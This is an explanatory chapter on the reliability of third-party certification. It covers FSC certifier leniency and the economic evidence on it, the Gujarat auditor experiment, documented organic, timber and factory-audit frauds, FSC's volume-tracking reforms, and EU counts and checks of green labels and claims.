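Some certified logging companies destroyed more intact forest than FSC allowed, and their auditors reported no major violation. The auditors may have missed the damage, but they also had an incentive not to report it, because the companies had hired them and could hire someone else next time. Economists have studied how strong this incentive is by comparing certifiers that compete for the same forests, and by changing who chooses and pays the auditor.

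### How certifier shopping works

Suppose a forest manager wants the FSC label and asks two certifiers for a quote. The strict one charges $8,000 a year and the lenient one $10,000. Other managers tell her that in a forest like hers, the strict certifier usually reports two major violations a year and the lenient one reports one. Correcting a violation costs her $5,000 on average. Her wood would carry the same label and sell for the same price with either certifier. Including corrections, the strict certifier would cost her $18,000 a year and the lenient one $15,000, so she hires the lenient one despite its higher fee.

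The strict certifier can win her back only by cutting its fee below $5,000 or by reporting less. If many managers reason as she does, strict certifiers lose clients and all certifiers feel pressure to be lenient, even without bribes or falsified documents.

FSC's rules slow down switching between certifiers. A forest manager may change certifiers every year, but must first correct any major violations the current one has reported. Anyone who changes more than once in five years must pay for an additional full audit. Certifiers stay strict mainly because the accreditation body can suspend them.

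Some auditors go well beyond leniency. FSC's *New public guidance from ASI on strengthening integrity in certification practices* (2026) announced a guide to the warning signs, which FSC's accreditation body developed after an analysis of certification in China. The guide covers bribery and pressure within certifiers to offer "easy audits". It also covers "ghost audits", where the certifier invents the paperwork for a visit that never took place, and "breeze audits", where the auditor and the client agree that there will be no findings. A list of warning signs does not show how common these practices are.

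### Inferring rigour from audit reports

The most detailed study of certifier shopping under a voluntary label is the first chapter of Isman's thesis, which the University of Toulouse catalogues under the name Johanna Obst. She collected FSC's published audit reports for 2015 to 2019 from the Americas, much of Asia and Africa, Oceania, and parts of Europe. Her data contain 6,250 observations, each covering one forest in one year, and 3,810 of them include the number of major violations the auditor reported, which averaged 0.6. Auditors reported none in three quarters of these audits and five or more, the threshold for suspension, in 2 percent.

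These counts do not directly measure how strict a certifier is, because nobody knows how many violations there were to find. Suppose a lenient certifier reports 30 percent of violations and a strict one reports 80 percent. If careless forest managers prefer the lenient certifier, its clients might have four violations each and the strict certifier's clients only one. The lenient certifier would then look stricter, because it would report an average of 1.2 violations per audit while the strict one reported 0.8.

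Isman therefore splits the expected number of reports into two factors:

reported violations = certifier's relative rigour × baseline violations

Baseline violations are the number of violations the largest certifier would report in the same forest if the audit were near its headquarters and no one from the accreditation body were checking. She predicts this number from recorded features of the forest, the audit and the country. A certifier has a relative rigour of 0.5 if it reports half as many violations as the largest certifier would in an otherwise identical audit. The method can rank certifiers, but it cannot measure what share of all violations any of them finds.

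Recorded features may leave out things that matter, such as how much a manager cares about the forest. To correct for this, Isman first estimates how likely each forest's manager was to choose each certifier. A manager whose choice seemed unlikely probably had a reason that the data do not record, and that reason may also affect how well the forest is run. Isman adjusts the expected number of violations for this link. The adjustment relies partly on an assumption about how the unrecorded reasons are distributed, which the data cannot fully test.

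The table shows how many violations each certifier would report for every 100 that the largest one reports. Isman identifies the certifiers only by number.

| Certifier | Ownership | Market share in 2019 | Reports before correction | Reports after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Private company | 16% | 170 | 154 |
| 3 | Private company | 5% | 142 | 127 |
| Several small ones | Mixed | 8% | 85 | 102 |
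| 1 (the largest) | Non-profit | 29% | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | Private company | 8% | 95 | 93 |
| 2 | Publicly traded | 4% | 75 | 64 |
| 5 | Non-profit | 14% | 60 | 60 |
| 7 | Publicly traded | 16% | 42 | 56 |

The correction raises the number of violations reported by the most lenient certifier from a quarter of the strictest certifier's number to a little over a third. The gap narrows because forests that chose the most lenient certifier seem to have been better run than their recorded features suggested. One would expect the opposite if careless managers sought out lenient auditors.

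The accreditation body's suspensions give the ranking some independent support. Between 2010 and 2020 it suspended only certifiers 2 and 7, both near the bottom. Non-profit status does not guarantee rigour, since certifier 5 is a non-profit and the second most lenient. The certifiers with the highest revenues tended to be more lenient, although Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation suggests that companies with more to lose should be more careful. With so few certifiers, this pattern could be a coincidence.

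The choice of certifier explains only a small part of why some audits report more violations than others. Features of the forest and the audit explain far more, and much of the variation remains unexplained. The count of major violations also misses other forms of leniency, such as reporting mainly violations that are cheap to fix or accepting poor corrections. Isman describes her standard errors as preliminary, so the order of certifiers with similar scores may not be reliable.

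Even so, a threefold difference can decide whether a producer follows the rules. In the earlier compliance example, with a premium of 20 and auditors catching 10 percent of cheats a season, complying was more profitable than cheating if it cost less than about 9.5. If the strictest certifier catches 10 percent, the most lenient would catch about 3.6 percent, and that limit would fall to about 4.9. A producer whose compliance cost is 7 would then comply under the strictest certifier but cheat under the most lenient.

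### When someone watches the auditor

Auditors reported 121 percent more violations when the accreditation body inspected their audit than in similar audits without an inspection. They may normally overlook more than half of what they would report under supervision, or they may be unusually strict when watched, which would make inspected audits a poor measure of normal work. The accreditation body may also choose to inspect audits where it expects problems. Isman adjusts for many signs of such problems, but the inspections were not random.

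Certifiers also reported 29 percent fewer violations for every 10,000 kilometres between their headquarters and the forest's region. She suggests that head offices may supervise distant auditors less closely. Both results are consistent with auditors being stricter when someone checks their work. The accreditation body rarely checks it.

### What leniency is worth to a forest manager

Isman also estimates how much forest managers would pay for a more lenient certifier. She compares the same certifier across regions and years, rather than popular certifiers with unpopular ones, because a lenient certifier may be popular for reasons other than leniency, such as efficiency. The accreditation body inspects a certifier's audits more often in some places than in others, and managers in those places can expect the certifier to report more violations. If managers avoid the certifier both where they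 expect more reported violations and where its fees are higher, she can compare the two effects to estimate the value of leniency in dollars.

On average, managers would pay about $4,100 more a year, over 40 percent of the average certification fee, for a certifier one standard deviation more lenient than its competitors. Such a certifier might report 30 of every 100 baseline violations where a competitor reports 50. By this estimate, managers are more than twice as sensitive to a percentage change in rigour as to the same percentage change in fees.

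The estimate depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that managers know exactly how often the accreditation body inspects each certifier in their region, though not which audits it will inspect. Real managers probably have only a rough idea from talking to others. The result also implies that the typical manager would pay over $22,000 to avoid one reported violation, whereas Isman roughly calculates that correcting one costs $13,600 on average. The two figures are of the same order of magnitude, but the estimated willingness to pay may be somewhat too high.

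Managers would also pay about $3,500 to stay with their current certifier, presumably because switching takes time and trouble. Only 3 percent of certified forests changed certifiers in a given year, so managers shop for a certifier mostly when they first seek certification or when a suspension forces them to find a new one.

### How much strictness a voluntary label can bear

Making certifiers stricter helps only up to a point, because forest managers can leave the scheme if they find it too costly. Suppose 100 certified forests each correct one violation a year. Somewhat stricter auditors might obtain 1.5 corrections per forest and drive 10 forests away, raising the total from 100 to 135. Much stricter auditors might obtain three corrections per forest but keep only 30 forests, reducing the total to 90.

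Isman used her estimates to simulate this trade-off for all the forests in her data, including those that had left FSC. She measured total quality by the number of violations auditors would report, assuming that forest managers correct reported violations. Forests outside the scheme count as zero.

In one set of simulations, she raised the minimum rigour of all certifiers directly. Doubling the minimum drove out only another 4 percent of the forests. Total quality peaked at 12 percent above its starting point, when the minimum was 2.6 times its current level. Beyond that, each increase lost more quality through departures than it gained through stricter audits. Once the minimum reached about 3.5 times its current level, total quality was no higher than under the current lenient certifiers, and further increases pushed it lower.

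Because a standard owner cannot observe every audit, it cannot simply order a certifier to be more rigorous, but it can have the accreditation body suspend the most lenient certifiers. The table compares the simulated effect of suspending them with the effect of making them as rigorous as the next most lenient certifier in each region.

| Certifiers targeted | Participation if suspended | Total quality if suspended | Participation if made stricter | Total quality if made stricter |
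|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lenient | −5.9% | +2.5% | −1.2% | +0.7% |
| Two most lenient | −12.9% | +3.7% | −5.9% | +3.3% |
| Three most lenient | −15.1% | +4.9% | −10.7% | +7.9% |

Suspending a certifier drives away more forests than making it slightly stricter would, because managers must find a new certifier and some would rather give up the label. But the managers who stay do not all move to the next most lenient certifier. Some choose a much stricter one because it has an office nearby or suits them in other ways, so suspending one certifier still improves total quality more. When three certifiers lose their licences, the departures matter more, and making all three stricter would be better if FSC had a way to do it.

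Suspending the most lenient certifier would produce a net gain of about 15 violation reports a year. Forests that remain certified would receive 62 more reports, but 48 would be lost because 57 forests would leave certification. The net gain is small compared with these two changes in reports, so a moderate error in either could turn it into a loss.

The simulations also leave out several reactions. Managers might run their forests better if they expected stricter audits, and the remaining certifiers might become more rigorous for fear of being suspended too. Both would make suspension more worthwhile. A forest that gives up its certificate may also keep some of its good practices, although the calculation counts such a forest as zero. But the data include only forests that have held a certificate, so they cannot show whether stricter audits would discourage others from ever applying.

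Isman estimates the overall benefit of suspending the most lenient certifier at about 23 million dollars. Nearly all of this comes from surveys asking consumers what they would pay for certified wood, and people tend to say they would pay more than they do in shops. The cost to forest managers and certifiers, a little under a million dollars, does not depend on these surveys.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

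*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed how auditors were hired and paid for a random half of the factories. Choosing the factories at random made it possible to separate an auditor's leniency from other differences between clients, which historical records cannot fully do.

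Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater. The scheme had safeguards on paper: auditors had to renew their licence every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

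The prices suggested that many auditors skipped some of the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly 480 dollars) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, and most plants in the study made textiles.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. About half continued under the old system. For the others, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed four things:

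- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

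Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with a fifth of the engineers' readings. The auditors apparently wrote down numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

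Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In Isman's model, a certifier's rigour is a mostly fixed trait, but the Gujarat results suggest that it can change quickly with incentives.

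About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The reduction came mainly from wastewater and from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. Plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold usually received a closure notice or lost their electricity, but those slightly above it rarely did. More honest reports therefore gave mainly the worst polluters a reason to pollute less.

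The pollution result is less certain than the result on false reports. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system, and it shrinks by nearly half when the researchers cap the top 1 percent of readings. They argue that the high readings were real, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

Every plant in the new system got all the changes, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy mattered. Reported pollution at these plants rose sharply at the start of the second year, when this pay began, and did not rise at the others. But the researchers did not randomly choose who received it, so something else may have changed at the same time. They doubt that a higher fee alone would have achieved much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money and still report inaccurately.

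These audits were compulsory, and a plant that failed to submit one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Unlike a forest manager in FSC, it could not respond to an honest auditor by leaving the scheme. About 30 percent of plants still submitted no audit in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. This share did not differ significantly between the two systems. A voluntary label that adopted the same reform might get equally honest reports but lose the producers who most needed to improve.

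### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

In Gujarat, plants lost both the right to choose their auditor and the duty to pay for the audit. The owner of a certification standard might find it easier to change only one of these. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, an experiment published in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, separates the two. Social audits check how a supplier treats its workers and its surroundings. The researchers varied whether the supplier chose the auditor, paid the auditor, or both, and gave auditors imperfect evidence about the supplier's practices.

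Auditors were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially if the evidence looked bad, but not when the supplier had only paid them. In testing why, the researchers found no sign of motivated reasoning, in which auditors persuade themselves that the supplier who chose them is a good one. The chosen auditors did not think better of the supplier's practices, and seem instead to have been lenient to return a favour.

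If this also holds outside the experiment, producers could keep paying for their audits as long as someone else chose the auditor. That would be much simpler than setting up a central fund. It also makes commercial sense, because producers could not threaten to take next year's fee to another auditor.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid them. But a supplier that pays may often choose the auditor too, and audit records cannot easily separate the effect of paying from the effect of choosing. The study also found fewer reported violations when an auditor had visited the factory before and when the audit team had less training or experience. These findings are correlations, so they may partly reflect differences between the factories.

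### Which reforms the evidence supports

The reforms differ in how directly anyone has tested them.

| Reform | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy, all together | Field experiment in Gujarat | Audits were compulsory |
| Pay for accuracy alone | Sudden change in Gujarat when it began | Not randomised separately |
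| Taking away the supplier's choice of auditor but not the bill | Behavioural experiment | No field test |
| More frequent accreditation inspections | FSC audit records | Auditors may be strict only while someone watches |
| Suspending lenient certifiers | Isman's simulation | Small gain that depends on the model |

Campaigners have asked FSC to assign certifiers at random and pay them from a fund, much as in Gujarat. Isman notes that she cannot predict the effect from her model, and suspects that FSC hesitates because the cost might lead forest managers to give up certification. The Gujarat reform nearly doubled the price of an audit. The increase might be smaller for FSC, whose fees may already cover proper audits, but stricter auditors would also find more violations for forest managers to correct. She estimates that many certified forests already gain little from the label. She concludes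 that beyond a certain point, audits can become stricter only if certified wood earns a much higher premium or governments make the rules compulsory.

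## Documented fraud under organic, forest and factory labels

Even a strict and honest auditor can approve a false claim, because an audit covers one company and the cheating may happen at another. Court files and press investigations show how frauds got past the checks, but they cover only cheats who were caught, so they don't show how common fraud is. Suppose the owner of one label exposes 2 of its 100 cheats, while the owner of another exposes 10 of its 20. The second label would look five times as bad in a list of known cases, although it has a fifth as many cheats.

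### Randy Constant's organic grain

The largest organic fraud case in American history concerned animal feed. Randy Constant, a farmer from Missouri, sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain between 2010 and 2017 and falsely marketed over 90 percent of it as organic. He admitted to sales of at least $142.4 million, according to *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2019). His 2016 sales equaled about 7 percent of the comparable organic corn and 8 percent of the organic soybeans grown in the United States. A federal judge sentenced him to 122 months in prison. Three Nebraska farmers who had supplied him received between 3 and 24 months, and a fourth grower received nearly two years, according to *Missouri Man Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office).

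Constant told customers that the grain came from his own certified fields in Nebraska and Missouri. He had bought some of it from other growers. Some came from certified fields sprayed with prohibited chemicals, and some was a mixture of organic and ordinary grain. His farming company held genuine organic certificates, according to Feed Strategy's *Sentences handed down to 4 in US organic fraud scheme*, but he made many of the sales through a separate brokerage. A customer who asked for proof could therefore have seen a valid certificate.

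Most of the roughly 140 million dollars in losses came from other farmers' grain, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chillicothe Man Pleads Guilty* (2020), so even a perfect inspection of Constant's own fields would have missed most of the fraud. Comparing how much he sold with how much his certified fields could grow might have revealed it. He sold about 1.5 million bushels a year, which would take 15,000 acres to grow at 100 bushels an acre. An inspector who knew the area of his certified fields could have calculated their maximum yield, but would also have needed the brokerage's sales figures.

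The false claim then spread to farmers who fed the grain to chickens and cattle and sold the meat as organic. Their certifiers would have seen invoices for organic feed and found nothing wrong, although most of the animals that ate the grain did not qualify as organic. The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* points out that the meat, milk and eggs were virtually indistinguishable from conventional ones. Prosecutors credit the Department of Agriculture's inspector general and the FBI, which investigated the scheme, with bringing it to light.

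Comparing quantities would not catch every dishonest grower. Mark Haines of Iowa received 33 months in prison for selling grain as organic when he had used treated seed, which organic rules forbid. He hid this from a state department, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*. If all his grain came from certified fields, the harvest would have matched the acreage, and detecting the fraud would have required checking the seed.

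### Soybeans that became organic at sea

Imports are harder to check because the farm, the exporter and the buyer may be in three countries with different certifiers. In 2017 the Washington Post traced 36 million pounds of soybeans that had travelled from Ukraine through Turkey to California in late 2016. The beans started out as ordinary soybeans at an ordinary price and were fumigated with a pesticide, but their papers described them as organic by the time the ship arrived.

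Changing the description in the paperwork added about 4 million dollars to the soybeans' value, or nearly 7 dollars per 60-pound bushel. The American broker said it might have received false certification documents. Customers had already received about 21 million pounds of the soybeans when the newspaper published its findings.

Reporters exposed the fraud, which involved a single voyage, by comparing shipping records from different stages of the journey. Each document may have looked correct to the person who received it. No American official had to confirm with the exporter's certifier that the cargo was organic, or that the exporter had bought enough organic soybeans to fill the ship.

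### The Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule

Both frauds exploited the trade between the farm and the final buyer. The US Department of Agriculture responded with the Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, which it published in January 2023 and which businesses have had to follow since March 2024. Its main requirements are:

- Most brokers, traders and importers of organic goods need a certificate of their own. Many had been exempt because they never processed or repackaged anything.
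- Every organic shipment from abroad needs an electronic import certificate, which the exporter's certifier issues and which states the quantity.
- Inspectors must check whether a business grew or bought enough organic goods to account for what it sold, and must trace some products back along the supply chain.
- Each certifier must visit at least 5 percent of its clients every year without warning.

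This rule would require an inspector of a brokerage like Constant's to ask where its organic grain came from. It would also require a soybean exporter's certifier to approve each cargo under its own name, which would make a forged certificate less useful.

The rule still leaves much to the individual inspector. Businesses do not report each domestic sale to a central register, so a trader who invents a supplier can go undetected unless somebody contacts that supplier. A farm expects one announced visit a year, and if its chance of a surprise visit is 5 percent a year, it would typically get one about every 20 years, although certifiers can visit risky farms more often.

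### A certified factory in Karachi

An audit can also fail at the site itself, where the auditor doesn't need anyone else's records. On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi whose main customer was the German discount chain KiK. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of them. In August, the factory had obtained a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. Social Accountability International, a non-profit in New York, owns the standard.

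The Italian certifier RINA issued the certificate on the basis of a local subcontractor's inspection, and the buyer relied on RINA. A shopper in Germany could not have discovered the danger, but a visitor to the building could have, since bars on the windows are harder to hide during an audit than a door that is usually locked.

The fire exposed the failure, but it is less clear whether the inspectors overlooked the hazards or ignored them. RINA denied responsibility. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire in an attempt to extort money from the owners, but the arson does not explain why so many workers could not get out.

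Unlike the grain frauds, this case does not depend on anyone having forged a claim. It also shows the limits of comparing documents, since a complete record of every shirt that left the factory would not have described the building's exits.

### Certified companies with a record of violations

Forest auditors have missed violations that were already on the public record. For *Deforestation Inc.* (2023), the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and 39 media partners spent nine months examining inspection records, court filings and data on environmental violations for companies in at least 50 countries. They found 48 auditing firms that had approved the practices of forest-products companies accused of offences such as logging in protected reserves or using false permits.

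Since 1998, communities, campaigners or government agencies have accused more than 340 certified companies of environmental crimes or other wrongdoing. About 50 companies held a certificate when an agency fined or convicted them. These 50 cases are much stronger evidence, because an accusation may be false and an accused company may have obtained its certificate before or after the events.

In Finland, courts had fined two forestry companies for felling trees in protected areas. The auditors did not mention the fines in their reports, and both companies kept their certificates. A Brazilian company advertised its certification despite 37 fines since 1998, some for storing and transporting wood without legal papers. In Indonesia, a network of forest monitors told the journalists that auditors had missed violations by at least 160 companies within a decade.

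These cases suggest that certifiers could catch some offenders just by searching court and government records before each visit. Such a search would miss many others, because many official databases do not name the company responsible. ICIJ believes its own count is almost certainly too low for the same reason.

Auditing firms replied that such failures were a small percentage of their work. Linda Brown, a co-founder of the certifier SCS Global Services, said critics were treating exceptions as the rule. The journalists looked for violators rather than a representative sample of certified companies, so their findings cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are. FSC's director general defended its environmental and social rules, and a spokesperson said FSC did not claim to solve deforestation alone. The rival scheme PEFC pointed to repeated assessments of its credibility.

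### How comparing volumes exposes false claims

Fraud can also begin after the wood leaves the forest. Phil Guillery, FSC's director of system integrity from 2011 to 2021, told Holst in *Former FSC Integrity Director* that auditors would check whether a company's supplier held a certificate, but not whether the volumes matched. A company could therefore sell far more wood as certified than it had bought.

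Suppose a sawmill sells 1,000 cubic metres of certified boards to a trader. The trader changes the invoice to 3,000, buys 2,000 cubic metres of cheap uncertified boards, and sells all 3,000 to two furniture factories as FSC-certified.

| Sale | Volume in seller's books | Volume in buyer's books | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawmill to trader | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Trader to factory A | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 |
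| Trader to factory B | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |

The trader's books show 3,000 cubic metres coming in and 3,000 going out, so an auditor who sees only those books finds nothing wrong. The sawmill's records are accurate, and both factories bought their boards from a certified supplier. Only someone who compares the sawmill's books with the trader's, a check called volume reconciliation, will notice the missing 2,000 cubic metres.

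A dishonest sawmill could help the trader by recording a sale of 3,000, but its log purchases would then not match its sales. If the forest owner joined in too, only a comparison with what the forest can yield would expose the fraud. Reconciliation therefore makes cheating harder because more companies must take part, but it works only if the records reach back to the forest. It also cannot show whether the logging followed FSC's rules.

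FSC already asks every company in selected supply chains for its volume figures and checks whether they match, a procedure it calls transaction verification. Peter Feilberg of the non-profit certifier Preferred by Nature told the environmental news site Mongabay that this can take one or two years without a shared data system. By then the products have long since reached consumers. He added that FSC could cover only a tiny share of its trade this way.

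The best-known example is snowboards, many of which contain paulownia, a light, fast-growing wood. According to Guillery, nearly every snowboard in Europe and the United States carried the FSC label for several years, and almost all of those claims were false. FSC (2025) says it uncovered the irregularities itself and blocked several companies. Since 2021 it has required documents that trace labelled paulownia back to a certified forest. When it checked the trade again in 2022, it found only one company making false claims. This suggests that close checking can work, although companies had good reason to comply so soon after an investigation.

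### Estimates of fraud in the FSC trade

Guillery also told Holst that he estimated 20 to 30 percent of FSC claims had been false during his time there, and that he had seen no sign of improvement. He was unusually well placed to judge but gave no calculation, and FSC rejected the estimate as outdated and unverified. A senior FSC official, speaking anonymously, told Mongabay that the true share was probably higher. Ewan Brown, who manages FSC certification at the British retailer Kingfisher, was more cautious and said even 5 percent would be too much, according to Wood Central's *FSC Passes Motion 30* (2025).

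In October 2025 the British campaign group Earthsight estimated that FSC fraud was worth 10 to 30 billion dollars a year. Forest Machine Magazine's *Fraud threatens collapse of world's biggest wood sustainability watchdog* reports that the analysis compiled FSC's own investigations into goods ranging from plywood and charcoal to toilet paper. Earthsight argued that the known cases represent so little of FSC's trade that the true total must be far larger.

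Mongabay lists three known cases, which Earthsight valued at 100 million, 50 million and 100 million dollars. Together they come to 2.5 percent of Earthsight's lower estimate, so the rest depends on how one extrapolates. Earthsight's *Fraud at FSC Briefing* (2025) lists Guillery's interview among its sources. Applying his 20 percent to yearly sales of 50 billion dollars would give 10 billion, and applying his 30 percent to 100 billion would give 30 billion. If Earthsight calculated its estimate this way, the estimate restates Guillery's percentages in dollars and does not confirm them. Mongabay could not independently verify Earthsight's figures.

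Laboratory tests of wood are more direct evidence, though they cover only a few products. World Forest ID, an organisation that FSC helped to set up, analysed 52 certified samples from the timber market and found that 46 percent did not come from the stated place of origin. Some samples carried PEFC's label, so Earthsight calculates that the share among FSC samples was between 36 and 55 percent. Mongabay reports that the mislabelled wood was birch and that experts suspected it came from Russia and Belarus, where FSC had suspended its trade certificates. One would expect fraud in birch, so the result is little evidence of how common fraud is in Canadian pine or Brazilian pulp. Such tests can also miss fraud, because they cannot distinguish certified from uncertified trees of the same species in the same country.

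Earthsight also noted that since 2022 the area of FSC-certified forest had fallen by 30 percent while the number of companies licensed to trade FSC wood had risen by 37 percent. The certified area per company has therefore roughly halved. This is consistent with traders replacing Russian wood with false claims, but also with many small firms joining. FSC attributed the growth in companies to market demand.

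Estimating the overall rate of fraud would require tracing a random sample of FSC claims back to their forests. FSC, journalists and campaigners instead select supply chains that look suspicious. Fraud is easy to find in those chains, so its frequency there cannot be applied to the whole trade.

### Who finds the fraud and what the cheats lose

By Earthsight's count, outsiders apparently triggered the investigations into nine of the ten frauds that FSC had confirmed on its website since 2017. One involved Polyprom, Ukraine's leading charcoal exporter. Earthsight says that journalists and campaigners had exposed the company's sale of uncertified wood as FSC charcoal before FSC detected it. FSC told Mongabay that its oversight was proactive and that outside tips were only some of its sources. FSC has since investigated birch plywood and blocked four companies. It also sent investigators to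 Kazakhstan, after which two companies left FSC and it barred a third from returning.

FSC's accreditation body told ICIJ that it had blocked 88 certified companies in five years, or about 18 a year. FSC has around 60,000 certificate holders. Guillery's estimate was of claims and not companies, but it can be read roughly as meaning that a fifth of these companies cheat. If so, a cheating company would have about a one in 700 chance of being blocked each year. In the earlier compliance example, with a premium of 20, following the rules would then pay only if it cost less than about 0.3. Certifiers can also suspend companies themselves, so the real risk is higher. But if fraud is as common as Guillery believes, blocking companies at this rate can deter very little of it.

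A block may not last long either. In October 2022 FSC blocked An Viet Phat, a Vietnamese company ranked by one industry list as the world's fifth-largest maker of wood pellets, for false claims on large volumes. Earthsight says the ban should have lasted three and a half years, but FSC let the company return after 14 months. A penalty that short is closer to losing the label for one season than for good, so it deters far fewer cheats.

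### FSC's vote on volume tracking

Years before these disputes, Guillery's team at FSC had built the Online Claims Platform to compare the volumes that buyers and sellers reported, but companies objected to sharing their data and FSC never adopted it. FSC has since developed FSC Trace, which records transactions on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Before the 2025 vote, FSC intended to make it compulsory only in supply chains it considered high-risk. FSC Trace also cannot detect wood that companies never record in it.

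Changing FSC's rules requires a majority in each of its three chambers, so the companies in the economic chamber can block a check on themselves. This happened in 2022 to a proposal to track volumes throughout the system, which FSC's *Motions Outcome* lists among the failed motions. According to Brown, whose company proposed it, the environmental and social chambers strongly supported the proposal, but it fell a few votes short in the economic chamber.

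Kingfisher tried again in October 2025 with a less demanding proposal, Motion 30, which the environmental group WWF seconded. An earlier draft would have introduced the system without another vote, but the version put to members that month called for a study first and left the decision on adoption to the next general assembly, in 2028. Jason Grant of WWF said that the change would impose costs on every certificate holder and that rushing it might break the system. Earthsight wanted the second vote removed and urged environmental groups to leave FSC if the economic chamber blocked the motion again.

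The motion passed (FSC, 2025). Every company in the chain of custody would report each sale of FSC material online, with the species and volume, and the customer could then confirm the entry (Robinson, 2025, *FSC General Assembly 2025*). In the example above, the trader could no longer turn 1,000 cubic metres into 3,000 without the sawmill's agreement. FSC must first assess the costs, data security and effects on companies, and then draw up a plan with a target date of 2030.

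FSC promised a work plan and timeline for each motion that passed. It said a draft revision of its chain-of-custody standards would open for public consultation on 15 November 2025. Its board made the integrity of the system a priority for 2026, and the guide to warning signs of bribery and invented audits followed that year. None of these steps requires companies to report their volumes. Until FSC requires this, its main protection against false claims remains the yearly audit of each company, along with investigations of a few supply chains at a time.

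## Counts of labels, checks of green claims and surveys of trust

The frauds in organic grain and certified timber involved labels that had outside inspectors. Many other products carry green claims that no outsider has checked, such as a leaf-shaped logo the maker designed or the word "eco-friendly". Public authorities have counted the labels and tested samples of the claims, and in September 2026 the European Union banned the kinds with the least support.

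### How many labels there are

The best-known worldwide count comes from the Ecolabel Index, an online directory. It listed about 340 labels in 2010 and about 450 by the mid-2010s, and the number has changed little since. The directory covers nearly 200 countries and goods from food to buildings and electronics. The usual figure for the EU alone is 230 eco-labels, almost half of which have very weak or no verification. The European Environmental Bureau, in *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, takes both numbers from the European Commission. The German newspaper taz, in *Neue EU-Richtlinie in Kraft*, dates the count to 2020 and adds that sellers had made up many of the labels.

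These counts measure how many schemes exist, not how often shoppers see them. FSC, with around 60,000 certificate holders, counts as one scheme, and so does a label that appears on a single brand of soap. A directory grows when its editors discover an old label, and it shrinks only if they notice that a label has been discontinued. Companies' own logos are the hardest to count because anyone can print one. The figures therefore support the claim that hundreds of labels exist and that many lack proper checks, but they are poor evidence that the number of labels is still growing.

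### How the Commission judged green claims

The most quoted figures on greenwashing in Europe come from a 2020 Commission study of 150 environmental claims. Mondaq's *The EU's New Green Claims Regime* reports that the study found 53.3 percent of the claims vague, misleading or unfounded and 40 percent unsubstantiated. Those shares equal 80 and 60 claims. They overlap, since a vague claim may also lack evidence, so they cannot be added together. Even if the 150 claims were a random sample, the 53.3 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

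The assessors checked whether each claim was truthful, clear, specific, accurate and unambiguous, as EU consumer law already required. A claim can fail this test without being false. For example, "kind to nature" on a bottle of shampoo is vague even if the shampoo does less harm than any other on the shelf. Press reports often say that more than half of green claims mislead, which is more than the study supports.

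A false claim can also pass the test. Randy Constant made false organic claims, but he held genuine certificates that he could have shown an assessor. The study measures how well companies explain and document their claims, but not how they grow, log or manufacture their products.

The results of a second check looked worse. National consumer authorities searched websites across several industries and picked out 344 green claims that seemed dubious. In results published in January 2021, they had reason to think that 42 percent were exaggerated, false or deceptive. For 59 percent, the company offered no easily accessible evidence. Because the authorities chose claims that seemed suspicious, the 42 percent does not apply to green claims in general.

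EEB also says that three out of four products on the EU market carry an explicit or implied green claim. The Commission study it links to covers non-food products, so the share may be quite different for groceries. A pale green background or a picture of a waterfall can count as an implied claim, so the total depends heavily on how strictly researchers interpret the packaging.

### What buyers recognise and understand

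Recognition of labels varies widely depending on who is asked. Nearly all the shoppers surveyed in the grocery stores that Hainmueller and colleagues studied knew what the Fair Trade label stood for, while only a minority of Americans recognised it at the time.

Grunert, Hieke and Wills (2014), in *Sustainability labels on food products*, surveyed 4,408 people in six European countries. Most expressed fairly strong concern about sustainability in general but less when choosing particular foods. They understood the word "sustainability" poorly but had a better understanding of four specific labels, including Fair Trade and the Rainforest Alliance's. The researchers suggest that some of these labels are self-explanatory. Few respondents said they used the labels much, and few did so in a test where they chose between products.

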